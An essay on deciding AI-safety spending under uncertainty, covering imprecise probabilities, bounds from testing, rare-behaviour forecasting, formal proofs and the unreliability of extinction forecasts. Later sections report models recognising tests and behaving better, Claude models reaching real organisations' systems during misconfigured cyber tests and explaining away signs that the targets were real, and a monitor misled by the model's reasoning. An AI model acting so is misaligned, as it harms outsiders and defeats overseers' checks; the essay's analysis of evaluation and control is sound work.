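In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, both as a description of real people and as a standard for rational ones. He showed that much of the theory survives without it. We can still score the options so that whenever a person prefers one option to another, the preferred one scores higher. But a higher score no longer implies a preference, and many different sets of scores will fit the same person's preferences.

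The economist Truman Bewley applied this idea to Knight's uncertainty in 1986. In his theory, a person has a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Suppose the officials believe that spending €1 million on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by between 0.1 and 10 in 100 million. If extinction counts as a loss of €100 trillion, the money would do between €100,000 and €10 million worth of good. Spending the same €1 million on flood defence would save €1.5 million. AI safety is better at the top of the range but worse at the bottom, so the officials prefer neither option.

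Bewley added an assumption of inertia, that people keep what they have unless an alternative is better at every probability in the range. Officials who reason this way will leave the million in flood defence if it was there last year. With the same beliefs, they would leave it in AI safety if last year's budget had put it there. So their choice is better evidence of last year's budget than of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

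Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities usually argue from the evidence people have rather than from how they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that ordinary probability theory seems to represent people as having more definite attitudes than they have reason for. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates the idea before arguing against it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems wrong to say that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54%, or any other exact figure. A faster brain or a better computer would not help, because the evidence is too thin to support an exact figure. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable.

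### Elga's two bets

Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks such ranges are still irrational, because they permit a foolish pair of choices. Let *H* be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose a person who cares only about money learns that they will receive two offers, one immediately after the other.

- Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false.

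Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5, so it is foolish to refuse both. If *p* is the probability of *H*, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10 dollars. Bet A is therefore worth taking when *p* is below 60%, and bet B when *p* is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so a person with a single probability always takes at least one bet. For a person whose probability is the range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from $12.50 down to −$5, and that of bet B from −$7.50 up to $10. Under a rule such as Bewley's, this person may refuse bet A and then refuse bet B.

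A defender of ranges could require people to bet as if their probability were the midpoint, here 45%. Elga replies that a ticket paying $100 if *H* is true would then be worth exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the single probability the defender wanted to avoid. The defender could instead say that refusing bet A should narrow the range to 60–80%, which would make bet B attractive. But by that rule, putting on a raincoat could make someone more confident of rain, although choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather.

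Another option is to say that someone who has refused bet A must take bet B, to avoid the bad combination of refusing both. Elga compares two situations in which Sally is considering bet B. In one she has already refused bet A, and in the other she was never offered it. She cares only about money, and bet B would bring her the same gains and losses in both situations, so Elga concludes that taking it cannot be compulsory in one and optional in the other.

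In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) later withdrew part of the argument, accepting that a person who looks ahead and judges each option by its lowest expected value in the range will not refuse both bets. She can see that if she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because together they guarantee $5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. So she takes bet A. In some other situations, however, this way of choosing requires a person to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

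Looking ahead may also help people who use other rules. In a July 2026 discussion of Grilo's (2026) summary of Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Michael St Jules pointed out that someone who takes bet A can no longer end up refusing both bets. Someone with a range therefore has a reason to take bet A that does not depend on the weather. Grilo objected that ranges are supposed to leave people free to refuse bet A. St Jules replied that they do when bet A is offered alone, but not when people know that bet B will follow.

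*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make sensible sequences of decisions. The weakest assumption may be the one in Sally's case, that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what a person has already turned down. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) identifies the same assumption behind a related argument, the money pump. Suppose an official cannot rank a flood project against an AI project. She starts with the flood project plus €1,000, swaps both for the AI project, then swaps the AI project for the flood project alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up €1,000 poorer. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap. Her refusal is irrational only if a rational choice must ignore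 what she gave up.

Even if Elga is right that people must have an exact probability, his conclusion doesn't help the ministry much, because it doesn't justify any particular number. He says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several different probabilities, as long as each is exact. An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25% would both meet his requirement.

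### "Refusing to quantify is refusing to think"

A more practical argument for numbers is that people who won't use them end up ignoring whatever is hard to measure. *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, an essay by the philosopher Richard Chappell, makes this argument about charity (Chappell, 2024). Chappell had given $1,000 to a group that tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp and that, by his estimate, spares them about 500 hours of severe suffering per dollar. Many people dismiss such causes because, they say, nobody can measure or compare suffering across species. Chappell answers that donors have to make trade-offs anyway, and that the realistic alternative to a rough estimate is gut feeling. Few people have gut feelings about shrimp, so in practice refusing to quantify means giving shrimp zero weight.

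A reader writing as "titotal" objected that many estimates are gut feelings with a number attached. Another replied that the number at least makes a gut feeling easier to criticise. Chappell agreed that people should not trust numbers blindly and may reasonably discount estimates based on weak evidence. He said he was arguing only against the view that different values cannot be quantified even in principle.

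DiGiovanni, also replying below the essay, called the choice between estimates and gut feelings a false dichotomy, because people can suspend judgement about the total consequences of their actions and choose for other reasons, such as moral principles that don't depend on those consequences. In his 2025 essay, he used the same distinction to answer the AI researcher Nate Soares, who had written that every decision is a kind of bet. A person who keeps a promise is betting, in a sense, that keeping it is the best thing to do, but she can do this without estimating how it will affect the world's total welfare.

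This is a good answer to the claim that refusing to quantify something always gives it zero weight. A ministry could spend half its budget on AI safety without estimating any probability, perhaps because it believes that a government must guard its citizens against anything that might kill them all. Chappell's claim is more plausible as a description of what usually happens. Officials who leave AI out of a cost-benefit table because they cannot put numbers on it give it zero weight in that table, and it will have no weight in their decision either unless they consider it in some other way.

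Both writers have since defended their positions at greater length. DiGiovanni now argues that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on the basis of all their consequences, for everyone, everywhere and for all time. His reason is that there are too many possible consequences that nobody has thought of or that people can describe only vaguely. In his view, being forced to choose doesn't change this, because it gives no impartial reason to pick one action over another. He thinks people can trust their comparisons on smaller questions if they understand how something works and have often succeeded with similar problems. A flood barrier meets both conditions, but a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe meets them much less well, even if the ministry counts only losses to its own citizens over the next few decades.

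In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) on DiGiovanni's argument. Chappell replied during the event with *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (Chappell, 2026), which distinguishes the question of how people should arrive at a probability from the question of which probability their evidence supports. He argues that the second question may have a correct answer even if nobody can describe a method for finding it. Philosophers have no reliable method for finding true answers either, but they still hold some views reasonably. His advice is to "use your best judgment, don't suspend it". For example, he thinks we can reasonably expect nuclear war to make the world worse, even though nobody can trace all its effects.

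A commenter asked Chappell to imagine an "Anti-Richard" who knows all the same arguments but judges that nuclear war would be good in the long run, perhaps because the survivors would be more careful. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's, or over a coin toss. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure could settle this, and that the same is true of the belief that the future will resemble the past. He said people have to decide which arguments are more credible. The commenter answered that some judgements have a track record. For example, people who thought it safe to jump off cliffs died, but nothing comparable has ever tested anyone's judgement about the effects of nuclear war over the rest of time.

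The commenter's objection seems right to me for the most distant effects, but much weaker for the nearer ones that concern a ministry. Chappell has shown that the evidence might support an exact probability that nobody knows how to find, but officials cannot put such a number in a budget. DiGiovanni has shown that they can decline to give a probability, but they then owe the public some other reason for their choice, and calling the risk undefinable doesn't explain why they chose as they did.

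### Probabilities that nobody believes

Economists have often avoided the question of what people really believe. Milton Friedman wrote in 1976 that he did not consider Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty valid. Following Savage, he held that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". He had argued in 1953 that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player does the geometry, even though the player doesn't. In the same way, assigning probabilities to people can help us predict their choices even if they have no probabilities in mind.

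Ellsberg's urn is a problem even for this modest claim, because no single probability predicts the choices people commonly make. Friedman's followers can call those choices irrational, but then they are describing how people should choose rather than how they do. We can also infer at most a limit on the officials' probability from one decision. Finding the exact number would take a long series of further choices, most of which nobody will ever ask them to make.

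Sunstein accepts that we can infer probabilities from choices, such as whether to fly or drive, but denies that this makes Knightian uncertainty disappear. We could also calculate probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars, strangers and strange noises, he argues, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in an unknown proportion, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. If a person agrees to draw, we still can't tell from that choice how many of the balls are blue.

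The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes, similarly argued in 1983 that it is always possible to get a number out of an adviser, but that this doesn't make it rational to act on it. A political scientist who had to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 could do so, but Elster doubted that anyone would even consider acting on the answer.

Their point matters most when officials use an inferred probability to defend the decision it was inferred from. Suppose the ministry keeps €1 million in flood defence, and an analyst infers that the officials think the money would do less good in AI safety. The officials cannot cite this belief as their reason, because the analyst would have inferred the same belief if they had made the same choice by tossing a coin. To justify the decision, they need evidence about AI safety work that was available before they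 decided.

Numbers can still help us judge a choice after somebody has made it, and Elster and Sunstein do not show otherwise. Suppose the ministry considers two projects that cost €10 million each. One saves €25 million only if AI develops quickly, and the other saves €25 million only if it develops slowly. The officials reject both because they cannot say how fast AI will develop. But together the projects would have cost €20 million and saved €25 million either way, so the officials gave up a net gain of €5 million. An auditor can show this without estimating how fast AI will develop or asking what the officials believe.

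## What can be bounded when behaviour cannot be predicted?

Officials who can't state a probability or a loss may still know a limit it cannot exceed, called a bound. If an AI system can cause at most €5 million in losses a year, spending €10 million a year to prevent them wastes money, however the system behaves. The usual way to find a bound on a probability is to test the system many times.

### What a clean test record shows

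Suppose the ministry is considering a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Testers ask it *n* questions and find no dangerous answers. They may have been lucky, so they can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If each answer is dangerous with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none of the *n* answers is dangerous is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

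(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

where ln is the natural logarithm. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 clean answers is 3 in 10,000. If people use the chatbot a billion times a day, that still allows up to 300,000 dangerous answers daily. The real number might be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A single dangerous answer among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

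The 5% convention makes this a 95% bound, meaning that if the failure rate were higher, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. That is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. A tester who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would reach almost the same limit and could reasonably attach a 95% probability to it, but one with strong grounds to suspect a hidden fault should be less confident.

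The trials also have to be independent. If the testers produced their 10,000 questions by rewording 100 originals, and all the versions of a question pass or fail together, they have effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

The same reasoning shows how little we learn from the absence of an AI catastrophe so far. The public has had ChatGPT for about four years, and no AI system has killed a million people in that time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 53% a year, which we would have accepted without any data. Even that bound assumes the risk was the same each year, although the models became much more capable. Biological weapons have a longer record, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk. But thirty years without an attack would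 lower the bound only to about 10% a year.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some industries require far lower rates. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flight. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years.

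In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software this way. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program that vote on each decision. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a program, and checking that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save.

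Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Anyone claiming a much lower failure rate must rely on other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was strong enough.

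AI systems are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent per answer, 3 billion test answers would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford. Deciding whether each answer is dangerous is harder. If an automatic checker wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000, staff will have 300,000 false alarms to read. If it misses a tenth of the dangerous answers at random, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers rises by only a ninth. But if the checker is another language model, it may have the same blind spots as the system being tested and could miss every failure of a certain kind, however many trials the developer runs.

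### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test that records only whether each answer was safe doesn't show how likely a dangerous answer was. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer the thousandth time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a dangerous answer to each question and used it to forecast failures that had not appeared in any test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

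1. Testers put a few hundred questions of one kind to the model, such as requests for instructions for making a poisonous gas. For each question they estimate the probability *q* of an unwanted answer. If they are looking for one particular sentence, they can calculate *q* from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, so they can measure a chance of one in a million without a million attempts.
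2. They keep the ten questions with the highest values of *q*.
3. They work out how the highest *q* grows with the number of questions. As the number of questions rises tenfold, −ln *q* for the riskiest question tends to shrink by a constant proportion.
4. They extend this pattern to the number of questions they expect from real users.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has −ln *q* = 16, a chance of about 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has −ln *q* = 12, or about 1 in 163,000. Asking ten times as many questions has multiplied −ln *q* by three quarters. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is 9 for 10,000 questions, or about 1 in 8,100, and 6.75 for 100,000 questions, or about 1 in 850.

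Jones and colleagues tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions about each. They tested on between 100 and 1,000 questions and forecast how risky the riskiest would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the questions instead of concentrating on the riskiest. But their forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average, so a minority must have been very far off.

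Companies write instructions to adapt a model to a job, such as acting as a health assistant. A second experiment tested whether any of up to 90,000 such instructions would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-protecting answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model that picks a safe option from a list may not act that way in a real task, where it has no list to choose from.

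The total risk can be high even when each question carries little risk. If a million questions each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. A developer who looked only for questions that reliably produce dangerous answers would miss this risk.

These forecasts are useful warnings before a release, but they are not bounds, since about a third of the main ones were too low. Jones and colleagues also checked them only up to a thousand times the number of test questions, whereas going from 1,000 test questions to a billion daily uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue that far, but checking it would require asking the billion questions that the method is meant to avoid.

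### When use differs from the test

Both the rule of three and these forecasts assume that real questions resemble the test questions. The chatbot's users, its instructions and the model itself can all change, for the reasons that make learning systems unpredictable in the first place. The testers can allow for this if they know how much of the chatbot's use falls outside their tests. Let *b* be the bound from testing and *u* the share of real use that the tests did not cover. In the worst case, every untested use fails, so the overall failure rate is at most

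(1 − *u*) × *b* + *u*.

With *b* = 3 in 10,000 and *u* = 1%, the bound is 1.03%, and almost all of it comes from the untested uses. Testing another million questions of the familiar kind would still leave the bound at about 1%, so the testers would do better to find out what else people ask. If the developer replaces the model, *u* rises to 100% until somebody tests the new one or shows that the old results still apply.

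Deliberate misuse is harder to allow for, because an attacker looks for the inputs that fail. If one input in a billion makes the chatbot explain how to poison someone, ordinary users may never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it. An attacker can also repeat a question, and one that works 1% of the time has an over 99% chance of working at least once in 500 attempts. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not learn from the model's replies, but real attackers do. Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers had the same weakness against programs written to defeat them.

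A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, as Anthropic warned in an assessment of its own models in September 2026. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100 of 10,000 clean trials are then evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. If it recognises every test, clean trials give no bound. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, and they can't safely rely on asking it.

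### Limits on ability, access and exposure

Testers can set some bounds on risk without knowing how the system will behave. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, point out that there is no risk unless hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present, so reducing any one of them lowers the risk. Engineers who see signs that a bridge may collapse can close it to traffic without knowing when it would fall. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing permission to build beside it, and reduce vulnerability by planning evacuations.

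Suppose the ministry's system decides 20,000 benefit claims a day and can pay up to €1,000 on each, so it can wrongly pay out at most €20 million a day. If it draws on an account that the treasury tops up to €5 million each morning, the limit falls to €5 million a day. If staff check the payments every week, the system can lose at most €35 million before they can stop it. None of these figures depends on what the system decides or why. The officials can plan as though the largest possible loss will happen, or they can combine the limit with an upper bound on the probability of a loss. If the loss is at most €35 million and its yearly probability is at most 1 in 100, the expected loss is at most €350,000 a year.

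A limit of this kind covers only the harm it was designed for. The cap on payments does not protect a family whose claim the system wrongly refuses, and the system could refuse every claim and stay under the cap. The ministry would need a separate limit for refusals, such as a rule that payments continue until a person confirms the refusal.

Exposure matters especially for learning systems because all copies of a model can fail together. Zanotti and colleagues note that even a minimal hazard can carry a high risk when enough people are exposed. If the ministry gives a new version to 1% of claimants for the first month, a fault that affects every copy can harm at most 1% of claimants in that month. This limit protects the other claimants only if the fault appears before the ministry extends the system to them.

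The European Union's AI Act also regulates AI systems partly by how people use them, rather than by predictions of their behaviour. For example, it bans systems that infer workers' emotions, but allows them for medical or safety purposes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, say the Act puts the severity of harm first. This makes sense when estimates of probability are poor. But the Act lets companies argue that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk, and Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could choose their measurements to get that result.

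Limits on ability are attractive because they hold whatever the model's goals. A model that cannot write working attack software, for example, cannot use it to attack a power grid. However, these limits are hard to establish. A tester who gets the model to write an attack has shown that it can, but one who fails may only have prompted it badly. Further training or better tools may also bring out the ability later. Companies' safety policies still rely heavily on ability thresholds. Murray and colleagues object that ability is only the source of the risk, and that the thresholds leave out who would attack and what they would target.

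One way to estimate the expected yearly loss from cyberattacks is to multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. An upper limit on every factor gives an upper limit on the result. If there are at most 50 attackers, each making at most 4 attempts a year with at most a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack costs at most €20 million, the expected loss is at most €200 million a year. But experts have to supply several of these numbers, so the limit depends on their judgement.

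A payment cap or a trial with 1% of users does little to limit the largest catastrophes, because the harm could spread to people who never used the system. The remaining options are to limit the system's abilities or its access. Limits on access are safer to rely on, since new abilities can appear with little warning. A developer can withhold money, passwords and the internet from a system without knowing what it would have done with them. But people still read an isolated system's answers and may act on bad advice. Customers will also press for more access, because it is much of what makes these systems useful.

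### What a formal proof covers

Many access limits depend on ordinary software, such as the program that enforces a payment cap. Engineers can sometimes formally prove that such a program works. The proof starts from an exact description of the program and of the property it should have, and a computer checks every logical step. Unlike testing, which only samples the possible inputs, a proof can cover all of them.

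Until recently, such proofs took experts years and were impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use, and in the process found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern 239 points at which a test program calls a library. They show that the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has over 150 million digits, so testing could only ever cover a tiny fraction of them.

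The guarantee is narrower than "this library is safe". A library that shrinks photographs could return a black square every time without crashing, and the proof would still hold. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger inputs or to programs that use the library in other ways. It also depends on how well a mathematical model of Linux on one type of processor, RISC-V, matches a real machine.

The supporting software can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on a programmer's blog, concerns a version of the compression library zlib that came with a proof in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. The blogger tested the library with many unusual inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need in order to run. The proof did not cover the runtime, so even a valid proof would not protect anyone from this error.

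Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a software verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof applies only to its own model and specification, and that choosing these well has become the hard part now that AI can do much of the proving. If the ministry had a proof that no payment exceeds €1,000, the system could still pay the same person fifty times. To prevent this, officials would have to specify a limit per person and decide how to count a claimant with two bank accounts.

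Claude's proofs are about ordinary programs, not about Claude itself. "Uses no memory outside its allotted space" can be defined exactly for a program, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "gives no harmful advice" for a chatbot. Formal proof is therefore more useful to the ministry for checking the software that restricts a learning system than for checking the system itself.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

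Every bound so far depends on assumptions, and any of them may be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

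where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is about 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

An error rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

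Experts make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tonnes, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

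A safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, is closer to the AI case because it concerned the end of the world. It relied on a calculation that put the chance of creating a particle that would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It was in fact flawed, because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies under bombardment by cosmic rays as evidence of safety, when nobody would be alive to observe a planet's destruction from its surface. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, but it depended on new assumptions.

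Some risk estimates are so small that the chance of an error in the argument behind them matters far more than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster in that case were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

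The weak part of the method is P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. A useful approximation is the probability a sensible person would have given before hearing the argument. For dropping a pencil, this is close to zero, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world. Ord and colleagues use the same example to answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, and add that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

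With AI, people's estimates of the risk start much further apart, at 1 in 1,000 for the sceptics Lohn described and 1 in 4 for the concerned group. Suppose a developer presents a safety argument that would reduce the risk to almost nothing if it were sound, and everyone agrees that it has a 1% chance of being wrong. If both groups keep their original estimates for the case in which it is wrong, the sceptics' estimate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the concerned group's to 1 in 400. Both estimates are 100 times lower, but the concerned group's is still 250 times the sceptics'.

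Independent arguments can lower the total risk. If a second argument for the same conclusion also has a 1% chance of being wrong, and its possible flaws are unrelated to the first's, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example, the risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any remaining ones would probably keep an electric charge, making their effects easier to detect in nature, and that old stars are evidence that stable black holes are harmless on relevant timescales. Arguments that share an assumption lower the risk much less, because one mistake can invalidate them all.

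### Tests that were not isolated

Isolation is one of the simplest safety arguments, because a model without an internet connection cannot break into a stranger's computer. Yet Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident. In each case, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open.

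If the isolation had worked, the chance of harming an outsider would have been zero, so all the risk came from the possibility that it had failed. Other protections were missing too, because testers normally switch off the safeguards that stop Claude's ordinary users from carrying out cyberattacks. The same outside company had built all the tests, so the four incidents were not independent. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which suggests that the limit on access was a good one but was not properly implemented.

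The models' behaviour was also worse than expected. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. Its checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means.

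A search of about 481 million records, mostly from training and testing, found no other cases as serious. The incidents involved seven runs, so the rate was about 1 in 70 million. But when Anthropic simulated conditions like those of the incidents, the model from the most serious incident did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The 1 in 70 million figure averages over situations where serious harm was nearly always impossible or pointless, while the 82% figure comes from a situation designed to provoke it. Neither is *the* failure rate of the model, and a ministry that knew only the first would badly underestimate the danger of a misconfigured test.

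Anthropic advises caution about the higher figures, partly because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's output had also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that recognises a test can therefore look more dangerous than it would be in real use, as well as less dangerous. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in real use is an open research problem.

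The incidents also show why a second safeguard may add less than it seems to. Anthropic later ran the records through a monitor, an AI system that looks for dangerous actions. In the most serious case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor relied on the model's account of the situation, so it could make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic could have made a more independent check by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each run, which doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

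## Are rough probability estimates better than none?

The ministry cannot use a test or a payment cap to find out how likely AI is to kill most of humanity. It has only people's estimates, and Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use them. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts, or companies relying on them in private. But a government has to justify its policies to the public, especially burdensome ones such as restricting the release of AI models, and they think it cannot do that with a forecaster's guess.

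### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a reputation for good judgement. Car insurers use past cases. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is good enough for setting premiums. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have looked at extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't tell from any of these cases whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

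Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of events that nobody has observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from records of thousands of small ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because asteroids follow known physics. The danger from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, which nobody can model in the same way.

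The remaining option is to rely on people's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent months estimating dangers to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, at least 100 times lower.

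The full range of the tournament's estimates was wider still. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the 5th percentile at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models behind it. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

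### How to catch a forecaster who exaggerates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting ordinary events is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare ones. They are answering the idea that a government might trust forecasters who can't explain their numbers if they have been right before. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same unless the true probability is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

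One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with true probability *p* below 1%, G's score is worse than F's on average by

(0.01 − *p*)²,

which is at most 1 in 10,000. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so over all events G's average score is worse by about 3 in 10 million. Luck shifts the scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F comes out ahead. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, needs around a hundred million. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

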